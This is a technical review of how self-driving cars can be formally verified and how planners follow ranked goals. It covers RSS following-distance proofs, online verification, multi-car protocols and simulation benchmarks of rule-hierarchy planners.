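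The verified property might be that if the agent believes its chosen plan will harm a person, it believes every other available plan will too. The agent never believed that driving on would harm anyone, so the "if" part was never true and the property held throughout. The proof is also compatible with the opposite mistake, where the system labels a real bin bag as a person and the car wrecks the van unnecessarily.

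According to Fisher (2015), verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does.

A second limitation is that the proof covers only choices among the available options. If the planner never generates the option of swerving into the van, the agent cannot choose it, and a proof about the agent's choices will not reveal the omission. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that one team was trying to fix this by letting the ethical part of a robot request more options when the existing ones were not ethical enough.

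The same 2018 paper argues for checking the decision separately from the evidence behind it. In its proposed design, specialised components assess safety, privacy and other matters, and a single arbiter applies the ranking to their reports. Engineers can then prove that the arbiter is correct and use other methods to measure the accuracy of the components. This division is reasonable because errors in ranking and errors in perception need different fixes. It would also help investigators after a crash. If the car in the example had recorded its beliefs, they could see that it had misclassified a person as a bag and had not ranked a van above a person.

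That use of the record assumes that the car's reported beliefs match its actual ones. Collenette and colleagues make the same assumption for their software adviser, which uses 313 machine-readable rules drawn from the Highway Code to advise a car on what it "must" or "should" do given its reported beliefs. They acknowledge that manufacturers may not deserve this trust, citing Volkswagen cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

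A proof can cover outcomes as well as the program's decisions if the model includes part of the world. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield studied a robot that tries to stop a person from falling into a hole. According to Dennis, they showed that the person does not fall if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger. They also used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance of a fall. Both results depend on assumptions about the world, which for a car would have to include the behaviour of other drivers.

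### Proving the wrong thing

Even with perfect perception, a proof is useful only if the formula means what its author intended. Sogokon and colleagues point out that an earlier proof, which showed that an unmanned aircraft obeyed three Rules of the Air, depends on translating the rules correctly and modelling the aircraft faithfully.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that having the people affected approve the ranking before anyone builds it is not enough to get the meaning right. Their example is a smart-home program that would not evacuate a burning house at night. The program assigned a value of 10 to people's safety and −1 to the electricity used by the lights. It also followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People needed the lights to find their way out at night, so turning them on was a slightly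 bad means to a very good end, and the program ruled it out.

Nobody had programmed the system to put electricity ahead of lives, and each line of the specification looked sensible. The researchers who built it could not agree on how to fix it.

The 2013 aircraft paper contains a smaller example, in which an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks the manned aircraft highest and the unmanned one lowest, so the agent turns left. The printed program listing has the four ranks in reverse. Under the paper's own definition, an agent with those ranks would continue towards the manned aircraft. This is presumably a printing error, since the text describes the right behaviour. But a check that the agent follows its stored ranking would pass with the ranks in either order.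 Catching the error requires a property that names the goals, such as "never risk hitting a person to spare the runway lights".

Checks of this kind fix a scenario and look for the choice that people expect. Dennis and Fisher regard them as closer to validation than to verification. They tried to verify that the smart home would always evacuate in a fire, by day or night.

A correct property can also be too weak. The four properties from the 2013 check require that if the chosen plan violates a goal, every untried plan violates something at least as grave. In the fuel emergency, the ranking prefers landing on the road, but properties of this form would also allow the aircraft to land among the power lines, because both options put infrastructure at risk. Dennis and colleagues point out that further similar properties can establish that the agent always takes the best option, but somebody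 has to notice that they are needed.

### Can people read the formulas?

Advocates of formal specifications often say that people can read and check them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, but none that had tested it on people other than the papers' own authors, so they ran an experiment to test it.

In one study, 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal methods, each judged 30 specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every movement plan that satisfied it would win the game. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lose. They saw the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and earned money for correct answers.

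On average, they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants also tended to make the more dangerous error of approving flawed specifications. When a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found a single winning plan. The equivalent mistake for a car is to approve a specification because it permits safe driving, without noticing that it also permits a fatal crash.

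Plain English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols each, far fewer than a set of traffic rules would need.

Siu and colleagues caution against applying the figure to professional work, because all the participants were new to the task and a wrong answer had no serious consequences. Experts also rarely check specifications by hand in this way. Studies of trained people have found higher scores. In one that Siu and colleagues describe, students on a specification course correctly interpreted symbols in another formal language 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022),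 by Greenman and colleagues, tested students and researchers who knew temporal logic. They did well at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas, which is what an engineer must do to turn a law into a specification.

Better teaching is another possible remedy. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a standard classroom method, but participants still had difficulty with signal temporal logic.

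Tools may help more. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translated an international standard's list of dangerous traffic situations into formulas, using a debugger that generates example behaviour satisfying a formula. If an engineer sees an example that should not count, the formula is wrong. The researchers found the debugger useful even though they were trained in logic. Siu and colleagues likewise recommend showing examples next to specifications and asking people to pick the valid one out of several.

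Both suggestions let people judge particular cases and leave the search through all cases to a computer. The annotators in *The Reasonable Crowd* made similar judgments when they compared two drives through the same scene.

The top goal is also easier to check than most because its main property can be stated in one sentence: if the agent believes that some available plan harms nobody, it does not choose a plan that it believes will harm someone. A legislator can read that without knowing any logic. But the property does not restrict the agent's choice when every plan harms someone, and a reader inclined to approve it could easily overlook that.

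## Proofs that depend on other road users

A proof about the decision program covers only what one car chooses. Whether that car collides also depends on people and software its manufacturer does not control. Several research groups have proved that vehicles avoid collisions, but their guarantees hold only as long as other road users behave as the proofs assume.

### What one car can ensure alone

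Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined a published controller that lets a car join a motorway, cruise and leave. Earlier work had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses it. They asked what one car with this controller can ensure when neighbouring cars may drive differently. They modelled the car as a set of states, such as passing the entry or driving on the motorway, linked by the actions available in each. Because a reckless neighbour can always cause a crash, the model allows a collision from almost every state.

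In their logic, a car ensures a result if its action brings that result about whatever the other cars do. It ought to ensure the result if all of its best actions do so. Model checking showed that the obligation never to collide holds only in the state "do not enter", where the car has given up joining the motorway. Even the obligation to avoid a collision at the next step fails in every other state.

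The obligation never to collide also failed when Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added the condition that no collision ever happens. The condition limits which futures count, but it gives the car no control over its neighbours. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a group task.

A weaker duty is not to deliberately ensure a collision. A car can meet this duty even when a collision is inevitable, since it then has no alternative. But the duty also permits an action that nearly always ends in a collision, because such an action doesn't ensure one.

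The researchers then added a second car and made a collision possible only if the first refuses to yield while the second drives aggressively. The first car can now rule out a collision at the next step by yielding at the entry. Whether it ought to do so depends on the scores its designers assign to each action. It is obliged to yield if yielding scores highest, but not if refusing to yield is also among the best actions. The same scores can have unwelcome effects elsewhere. When the most considerate driving scored highest, an ambulance lost its permission to leave the motorway early.

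### Winning strategies and assumptions

In game theory, a winning strategy is a plan that achieves a player's goal whatever the other players do. A car in ordinary traffic has no winning strategy for avoiding all collisions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. The car cannot stop the others from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

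A proof becomes possible once it assumes that other road users stay within stated limits. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes these limits as a contract. When it plans, the car may rely on others keeping to them, and it must keep to them itself so that others can rely on it. His proof about following another car assumes, for instance, that no comet will hit the car in front and stop it instantly.

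Narrowing the limits assumed for other drivers' behavior lets the car keep up with traffic instead of driving very cautiously, but drivers will break those limits more often, making the assumptions less reliable.

### The following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The simplest sets the distance a car must keep from the car ahead.

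Let the rear car drive at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car may brake at any moment, but at no more than $b_{\max}$. The rear car needs up to $\rho$ seconds to respond. In the worst case it is still accelerating at $a$ during that time, so it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches the speed $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The required gap is the rear car's longest stopping distance minus the front car's shortest:

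$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Comparing stopping points is enough because the formula assumes the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap may grow at first, but after that it only shrinks, so it is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

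Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car:

$$d_{\min} = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 - 56.3 \approx 83\ \text{m}$$

The 83 m gap is 2.8 seconds of driving. If the front car stops instantly, perhaps because it has hit a stationary lorry, the last term is zero and the rear car needs 139 m. A car following at 83 m and braking at only 4 m/s² would hit the wreck at 76 km/h. If its tyres allow 8 m/s² and it brakes that hard, it stops 6 m short. Assuming gentle braking therefore leaves a margin for cases that the theorem excludes.

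The formula is very sensitive to that assumption. Assuming that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s² reduces the required gap from 83 m to 21 m. Road conditions matter for the same reason. *VLM-CASE* (2026) limits the assumed braking to what the surface allows and adds distance when visibility is poor. On snow that allows only 2.9 m/s², the rear car in the example would need about 130 m if the car ahead is on a dry patch and can still brake at 8 m/s².

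A safe distance at one moment doesn't guarantee safety later, so RSS also requires the rear car to brake when the gap becomes too short. Once its response time has passed, the car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The car starts out safe and stays safe until the gap falls to the minimum. The formula ensures that the prescribed braking then prevents a collision, and the argument repeats once the gap is long enough again. A computer therefore only has to check present speeds and distances, without predicting what the front car will do.

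*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised this model in KeYmaera X, a proof tool for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and proved that the model is free of collisions. The paper also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, to compare it with simulated driving.

### No collision by the car's own fault

The following distance makes precise one of RSS's five rules, not to hit anyone from behind. The others are not to cut in recklessly, not to take the right of way unless it is given, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident whenever possible without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue there would be no accidents if all road users followed the model. If somebody doesn't, a car that follows it may still be in a crash, but under the model the other party is responsible.

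RSS replaces the goal "no collision" with "no collision that is the car's fault", which a manufacturer can promise without controlling other road users. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* concludes that a car using the model "will never cause an accident". This follows from the model's definitions and assumptions. Mobileye also forecasts that such cars will be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than cars with human drivers.

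These proofs appeal to manufacturers partly for legal reasons. Hasuo notes that unclear responsibility exposes manufacturers to unpredictable liability, and a record showing that the car kept safe distances would be strong evidence of responsible driving.

But avoiding fault is a different goal from protecting life. RSS ranks avoiding a sudden obstacle above obeying lane rules. Its fifth rule, according to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* web page, is that a car should veer into the next lane to avoid such an obstacle, provided that it causes no other collision. In the earlier case of a pedestrian fifteen metres ahead and empty parked cars along the kerb, steering into a parked car would be another collision, so the rule as worded does not require it, even to save the pedestrian's life. German law gives human life the highest priority, which suggests that the car should steer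 into the parked car.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object to how RSS treats accidents between other vehicles. An RSS car considers each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This keeps the computation small and the limits consistent. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. But checking each neighbour separately ignores crashes between two of them, even if the car's own driving contributed. A car that brakes repeatedly for no reason may make the driver behind brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic, failing to refrain from something avoidable amounts to doing it, so they conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents.

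The opposite error is also possible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS may wrongly assign responsibility to a car that departs from the prescribed response in a way that helps others. An example might be a driver who brakes less than RSS requires to give the lorry behind more time to stop.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assesses responsibility differently, by replaying a crash with a reference driver model from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and checking whether that driver would have prevented it. Since the model driver only brakes and accelerates, the method misses crashes that only steering would have prevented, so its count of preventable crashes is a lower bound.

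The rules also cover too little. Each formula applies to one kind of situation, and Hasuo thinks there are a huge number of situations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents too vague to formalise. The rule on right of way needed an addition, because traffic stops if every car waits for others to give way and none is required to. Perception errors can make a car estimate a distance of 60 m as 83 m.

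Hasuo describes a partial remedy in which a monitor checks the main planner. The planner may be a neural network that nobody can verify, but when it is about to violate an RSS safe distance, the monitor hands control to a much simpler program that carries out the prescribed braking. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simpler program. In situations that no RSS formula covers, the main planner drives unsupervised.

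### Who sets the numbers

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² and the car behind assumes a maximum of 8, the theorem no longer applies. The rear car cannot inspect the front car's brakes, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values for such assumptions. An extremely high limit would cover every case, but each car would then have to treat the car ahead as if it were standing still.

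The engineering association IEEE addressed part of this problem in its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846. For each of a set of common driving situations, the standard lists the assumptions a safety model has to include about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as their maximum braking, acceleration and response time. A certifier can use the list to check whether a developer has overlooked an assumption. But the standard does not set the numerical limits, so two developers can both conform to it and still disagree about how hard the car in front might brake.

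### Checking every plan on the road

RSS needs a separate formula for each kind of situation. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues avoided this in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020) by having the car verify its own plan while driving. The method computes every place that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. It accepts a plan only if the car stays clear of all those places and has a fallback manoeuvre that brings it to a safe state. If the next plan fails the check, the car carries out the fallback it has already verified.

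Pek and colleagues tested this in urban scenes recorded from real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when they paired the method with a planner that ignored other road users. This is strong evidence that a safety layer can correct a very bad planner. But the guarantee holds only if other road users obey the law, so it doesn't cover drivers who run red lights, who are among those the car most needs to avoid.

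The method also does little to rank plans. It separates plans that are safe under its assumptions from plans that aren't, and lets the planner rank the safe ones by comfort or progress. When every plan and fallback leads to a collision, the planner needs another way to choose the least harmful one.

### Rules for every car at once

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol for all the cars in a road network and proves what follows if every car obeys it. In its model, cars move in steps on a grid of streets. Each car ranks its possible actions by ten rules arranged in tiers. Safety and traffic law rank above progress, and rules on the same tier are not ranked against each other. Each car also keeps a backup plan to brake as hard as possible in a straight line until it stops.

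The proof shows how a ranking can guarantee an outcome. At the start, every car can carry out its backup plan safely, so each has at least one action, braking, that satisfies the rules on safety and traffic law. The ranking never places an action that breaks those rules above one that satisfies them, so the car intends a compliant action. A further check rejects any action that would hit another car or leave it without a safe backup plan. Every car can therefore still brake safely after the step, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

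Without that starting condition, as when a pedestrian steps out inside the stopping distance, the ranking cannot prevent a collision.

In Cai and colleagues' model, if two cars want the same space, the one that has waited longer goes first. This requires cars to tell each other, without communication errors, what they intend and how long they have waited. The proof also requires traffic lights at every junction and no more than two lanes in each direction. The researchers acknowledge that their model has no pedestrians, cyclists or imperfect sensors.

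Cars could satisfy a safety requirement by standing still, so the researchers also proved that every car eventually reaches its destination, provided traffic is sparse. If there are enough cars to fill the smallest loop of streets, each may end up waiting for the one in front. The researchers also ran simulations with more cars than the proof allows, 100 on each of three maps, and saw no collisions and no such deadlock. Within 250 steps, 77% of cars had reached their destinations on the straight road, compared with 36% and 43% on the two city grids.

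### When two cars disagree

Cai and colleagues assume that all cars use the same ranking and know one another's intentions. Damm and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their model, two cars are in conflict if each could achieve its goals with the other's help but they cannot both achieve all their goals, and each has to decide based on beliefs that may be wrong.

In the earlier lane-change example, car A has an obstacle ahead and car B is approaching in the next lane. Suppose A's radar indicates that B is fast, while its lidar indicates that B is slow. A treats each consistent combination of its evidence as a possible world and looks for a strategy that achieves its goals in all of them. If A's only goals are to drive slowly and avoid a collision, it can stay in its lane until B has passed, which works in both worlds. But if its goal is to pull out behind B if B is fast and ahead of B if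 B is slow, no single strategy works in both worlds.

Damm and colleagues propose four steps, each of which requires more cooperation and reveals more than the one before:

1. **Share observations.** B reports that it is driving fast. A trusts this more than its own sensors and decides to pull out after B.
2. **Share strategies.** B might still slow down so much that A would rather go first. B tells A that it doesn't intend to.
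3. **Share goals.** If B won't reveal its plan, A asks it to adopt A's goal that B should stay fast.
4. **Agree which goals to sacrifice.** If the goals still clash, the cars choose the most valuable combination that they can achieve together, and A waits.

The ranking is used to resolve conflicts only in the last step. Many conflicts disappear earlier, because the cars had wrong information about each other and a solution that suited both already existed. But trusting messages creates a new risk. If B is moving fast but wrongly reports that it is slow, A may pull out in front of it, even though both cars rank avoiding a collision first.

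An earlier version of the model, in *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), assumes that the other car, B, will follow some strategy that achieves its own goals, while the rest of the environment may behave as badly as possible. A driver who has fallen asleep fits the assumption about the environment better than the one about B. The analysis also considers a single moment, so it does not cover how beliefs change as the cars keep moving.

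### Rankings that change with the situation

In 2025, Rakow and colleagues extended the model to cars whose ranking of goals depends on where they are and what they are doing. They divide driving into what they call value-aligned operational design domains. Each domain's definition specifies which goals the car may sacrifice on its own authority, how those goals rank, and who takes over when the car lacks the authority to resolve a conflict.

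In one example, a car on a motorway journey may trade lower emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow against one another, none of which outranks the others. The car may enter this domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it will have to leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control.

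Before a handover, the car has to explain the conflict to whoever will take over, whether a driver, a remote operator or another program. It must also estimate the last moment at which a response would still help, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. These steps take time. A car at 50 km/h covers fifteen metres in 1.1 seconds, so nobody can take over when a pedestrian steps out at that distance. Handover therefore suits conflicts that the car can predict, and the car must already have a ranking of goals for sudden emergencies.

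Changing rankings also make certification harder. If "protect life" must come first everywhere, the certifier has to check that it tops the ranking in every domain and stays there while the car switches between domains. Rakow and colleagues leave open what it means to uphold a value over time, but suggest, among other options, a target such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. Such a target is reasonable for emissions but would be unacceptable for protecting life.

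### One lane change, three kinds of neighbour

The effect of these assumptions is easiest to see when only one car in a scene changes. On a dry motorway, a certified car A follows car B at 30 m/s, keeping the 83 m gap calculated above. Car C, driving at the same speed in the next lane, moves into the gap and then suddenly brakes at 8 m/s². Car A holds its speed for 0.5 s before responding, and can also brake at up to 8 m/s².

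| Car C | Distance ahead of A after merging | Assumption that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, with the same limits as A | At least 83 m | None about behaviour | A stops in time, even braking at 4 m/s² |
| Uncertified system | 21 m | C judges gaps by the same numbers as A | A avoids C only by braking at more than 7 m/s² |
| Human driver | 10 m | C's driver has noticed A and will not cut in recklessly | A hits C with a speed difference of 14 km/h, despite braking at 8 m/s² |

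The certified C signals and waits while A drops back, which may take a while on a busy road. Physical assumptions can still fail, for example if A's tyres are worn. Certification also has to mean the same thing for both cars. If C holds a certificate from elsewhere and can brake at 10 m/s², then A, following at 83 m, could hit it at 34 km/h. This is the formula's worst case, in which A speeds up at 3 m/s² during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². A could prevent the collision by braking harder, but the proof would no longer cover the case.

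In the second row, C's developer has assumed that following cars will brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, so its software calculates that 21 m is enough. C is driving safely by its own standard, but no recognised body has compared that standard with A's, and A's manufacturer has no independent evidence of what C will do. The next software update could also change C's behaviour.

The human driver has overlooked A. He can take part in the exchange that Damm and colleagues describe only by using his indicator, and he does not calculate gaps with a formula. But he is subject to traffic law, and researchers can measure how closely people follow and how quickly they brake. These measurements show how often drivers exceed a limit, so A's manufacturer can derive at most a guarantee of bounded risk from them.

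The behaviours in the table are examples. An uncertified system might leave a 100 m gap, and many people merge carefully. When C leaves too little room, it usually doesn't brake in the next few seconds, and A drops back without a collision.

A's guarantees of priority and of causing no accident both hold in all three rows, even if people in C are hurt. The first holds because A brakes as hard as necessary, or as hard as it can if that is not enough, regardless of the effect on comfort and punctuality. The second holds because, under the model, C is at fault for cutting in.

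A vehicle that doesn't follow the rules also affects the proofs about those that do. Cai and colleagues' theorem requires every vehicle to follow the protocol, so if one doesn't, the theorem guarantees nothing, even for two cars that comply. RSS compares cars in pairs, so its proof that A will not hit B still holds while C breaks the rules in another lane. But if C runs into B, B may stop far more abruptly than its brakes would allow. A then needs 139 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², although both A and B are certified and neither has broken a rule.

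## Simulation tests of planners that follow a ranking

A planner has to find the trajectory that the ranking defines as best. A car can combine steering and braking in countless ways over the next few seconds, and the planner must finish its search before the scene changes. Researchers compare search methods in simulated traffic, where they can replay the same near-miss hundreds of times without endangering anyone.

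### Ways to find the best trajectory

The most literal method handles one goal at a time. With the pedestrian at fifteen metres, the planner first searches for the lowest life score it can reach. It then searches the trajectories with that life score for the lowest collision score, and so on down the list. Each goal adds another search, which must preserve the scores reached in all the earlier ones.

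Path search treats the road as a network in which each link has one score per goal. The program extends paths link by link and drops any path that ranks below another path to the same place. This works for scores that add up along the way, such as travel time, but not for scores that depend on a single worst moment, such as the furthest a car strays over a lane line.

If some goals are unranked, a large network can also have very many optimal paths, none better than another. In *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (August 2026), Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn group paths that reach the same place with similar scores on the goals, and keep one path from each group. Their method runs about a hundred times faster than searches for every optimal path. They prove that for each optimal path, the results include one that matches it within a tolerance the designer chooses.

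The tolerance can hide large differences between paths. In one example from Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, the tolerance is 10% and two paths score (1, 1,000,000) and (1.001, 1), with the more important goal first. Either path may stand in for the other because their scores on the top goal are within 10%, however much they differ on the lower one. The researchers considered a stricter definition, but it lacks a property that their proof needs. A designer can at least set the tolerance for "protect life" to zero, so that no path can stand in for one with a better life score.

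A planner can also fold the whole ranking into one number and hand it to an ordinary optimiser. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at the chipmaker NVIDIA, in what they believed was the first planner to follow a ranking in real time. Their reward for a trajectory under $N$ goals is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \tfrac{1}{N}\rho_i\right)$$

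where $\rho_i$ is the margin by which the trajectory meets or misses goal $i$, and the step function is 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. They set $a$ to 2.01. With three goals, meeting the top one then earns 8.12 points, while meeting both of the others earns only 6.05.

Seven to ten times a second, the planner scored 7,776 rough paths and refined the best one. In one simulated scene, a stationary car blocked the lane and the planner's car was going too fast to stop. It passed in the next lane if there was a gap and on the hard shoulder if there wasn't. When it approached slowly enough to stop, it stopped, because the speed goals ranked below the lane goals.

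These results came from six scenes in which the planner was given the other vehicles' future paths. The reward is also poorly suited to unavoidable collisions. When no path meets the top goal, crash severity affects the reward only through the average margin over all goals, so a path with a harder impact can score higher because it stays closer to the desired speed.

### Packing an overtaking manoeuvre into an integer

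Halder and colleagues also reduce the ranking to one number, but their number reflects how badly a trajectory misses each goal. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The goals, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane.

Halder and colleagues first define a violation score. They add the depth of the violation to a weighted measure of how long it has lasted, and use the largest sum. They include duration because two trajectories may swing equally far over the lane line, although one returns and the other stays out. They include depth because a score based only on time would treat a wheel over the line the same as a whole car in the oncoming lane. With the weight they chose for their traffic tests, another 0.2 seconds out of lane adds as much to the score as another metre over the line.

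Next they sort the scores into bands. Collision gets a yes or no, progress gets six bands of violation and lane keeping gets three, with zero for full compliance. Finally they combine the scores into a single integer, with one binary digit for collision, three for progress and two for lane keeping. The integer equals 32 times the collision score plus 4 times the progress score plus the lane-keeping score.

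| Trajectory | Collision, progress, lane | Integer |
|---|---|---|
| *b*: passes and returns to its lane | (0,1,1) | 5 |
| *a*: passes but fails to return | (0,1,2) | 6 |
| *c*: gets furthest but fails to return | (0,1,3) | 7 |
| *e*: stays in lane and makes little progress | (0,5,0) | 20 |
| *d*: collides | (1,4,0) | 48 |

The lowest integer wins, so the car follows *b*. The packing preserves the ranking of the banded scores, like the base-five weights earlier.

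However, banding can change the original ranking. Trajectory *c* makes slightly more progress than *a*, so a strict comparison puts *c* first. But both progress scores fall in the same band, from 5 to 7, so the two are ranked by lane keeping, which puts *a* first.

The researchers measured the effect of banding on a simple problem with eight ranked goals, for which they could calculate the exact answer. With five bands per goal, the banded solution met the third goal, which the strict solution could not, by violating the second more than necessary. A guarantee of priority forbids this trade. In 10,000 random versions of the problem, the average unnecessary violation shrank as the number of bands increased.

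### Twelve goals in 1,750 scenarios

The larger test used 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for comparing planners, and ranked 12 goals. Staying within the car's own speed and steering limits came first, avoiding collisions second, and making way for a nearby ambulance third. Safe distances, lane keeping, right of way and speed limits ranked below these, and keeping to the schedule came last.

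The planner looked three seconds ahead. To make each plan, it tried about 11,000 random variations of steering and acceleration over 20 rounds, gradually narrowing the search around the better ones. In one demonstration at a busy junction, the car pulled aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when another driver cut in. When the researchers scored violations by duration alone, the car left the road and did not return to its lane.

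For comparison, they also solved the goals one by one with the same random sampling. After each goal, this version discarded every candidate that fell short of the best result so far. It found no acceptable plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, its plans were almost as good as those of the new method, but took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the new method. Part of the failure rate comes from the sampling, since random candidates rarely match an earlier result exactly. A solver that handles such constraints directly might fail less often.

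Even 0.38 seconds is slow for computing a plan in a moving car. The simulation updated the plan every 0.2 seconds of simulated time and could pause until the planner finished, but a real car at 50 km/h travels 5.3 metres in 0.38 seconds and 68 metres in 4.9 seconds.

Halder and colleagues also ran five other search programs, allowing each about the same number of candidates. Their own program did at least as well as each rival in 74% to 93% of the scenarios, so the strongest rival found a better-ranked plan in about a quarter of them. The mathematical guarantee that a top-ranked goal comes first depends on the planner finding the optimum, which this planner often fails to do.

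The choice of bands matters more for anyone who wants life to come first. Ten of the goals had 31 bands of violation each, but collision had only one. If every path leads to a collision, a scraped mirror and a fatal impact get the same score, and the planner chooses between them using the ambulance, distance and lane goals. Hitting a pedestrian also scores the same as hitting a van. A designer could fix both problems by adding more bands and a separate goal for people, which the method allows, but the 1,750 scenarios did not test such a ranking.

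### A highway merge with a proven gap

The algorithm that Wongpiromsarn published in September 2026 returns a plan together with a "certified gap", a limit on how much the plan could still improve on each rule. A random search gives no indication of how far its answer is from the best one. "Certified" here means mathematically proved, not approved by a recognised body.

The method, branch and bound, treats the set of possible plans as a box and tests the plan at the centre. It also uses a limit on how fast risk can change between neighbouring plans. Suppose the central plan has a risk of 5 and no plan in the box can differ from it in risk by more than 2. Every plan in the box then has a risk between 3 and 7. If the program has already found a plan with a risk of 2.5, it can discard the box without testing the rest. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half. The gap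 is the difference between the lowest risk found so far and the lowest risk possible in any remaining box.

The program takes the rules in ranked order. Once it finds a plan within a rule's risk threshold, it stops trying to lower that risk, removes the boxes that certainly exceed the threshold and moves on to the next rule. It doesn't have to solve any rule exactly before continuing.

In the simulated merge, a car travelling at 15 m/s has five seconds to move between two cars in the next lane. The top rule is to avoid a collision. The lower rules are to avoid forcing the rear car to brake hard, keep a three-second headway and keep the ride comfortable. Wongpiromsarn sampled 200 versions of how the other two drivers might behave, including reacting late or not at all, and scored every rule except comfort by its average over the worst 5% or 10% of cases.

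The initial path exceeded the limit on the rear car's braking and broke the comfort rule. Within 22 milliseconds, the program found a path that broke only the comfort rule, and by less than before. It returned that path after about 50 milliseconds.

Those times exclude the simulation itself. The program needed about 370 risk values per plan, and each value for an upper rule required replaying all 200 versions, or up to 74,000 simulated merges per plan. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to estimate the risks in practice, but the proof of the gap assumes exact values. The proof also assumes a correct limit on how fast risk changes. The limit used in the test was estimated from samples and then increased as a precaution.

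The thresholds also let a rule count as satisfied when the vehicle falls short of it. The headway rule allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of cases, so a one-second gap passes. The collision rule allows an average overlap between vehicles of 1.5 cm in the worst 5%, which is ten of the 200 versions. One merge in 200 could therefore run 15 cm into another car without breaking the top rule, though the paper doesn't report that this happened. A certifier would need to see the thresholds as well as the ranking.

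### A benchmark of ranked rules

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores any driving system against a ranking of goals, whether or not the system itself uses that ranking. The other tests in this section all examined planners built around a ranking. The benchmark's 19 goals can form more than 10³⁵ partial orders, so it sorts the goals into seven groups and ranks the groups. By default, safety-critical rules come first, followed by rules about staying on the road and on the correct side. Progress and comfort come last. Users can reorder the groups, for instance to let an ambulance put progress above road rules.

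The ranking matched the majority preference on about 81% of the pairs of drives that human annotators compared for *The Reasonable Crowd*, while a typical annotator matched it on 84%. Reordering the groups for each scene, with safety-critical rules fixed at the top, raised the ranking's agreement to about 86%. In one scene, pedestrians walked close to the car. The default ranking favoured swerving to keep more distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

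The results also depended on how the rules were defined. When the researchers judged "correct side of the road" by the car's centre instead of its whole outline, a different drive ranked higher in 69 comparisons.

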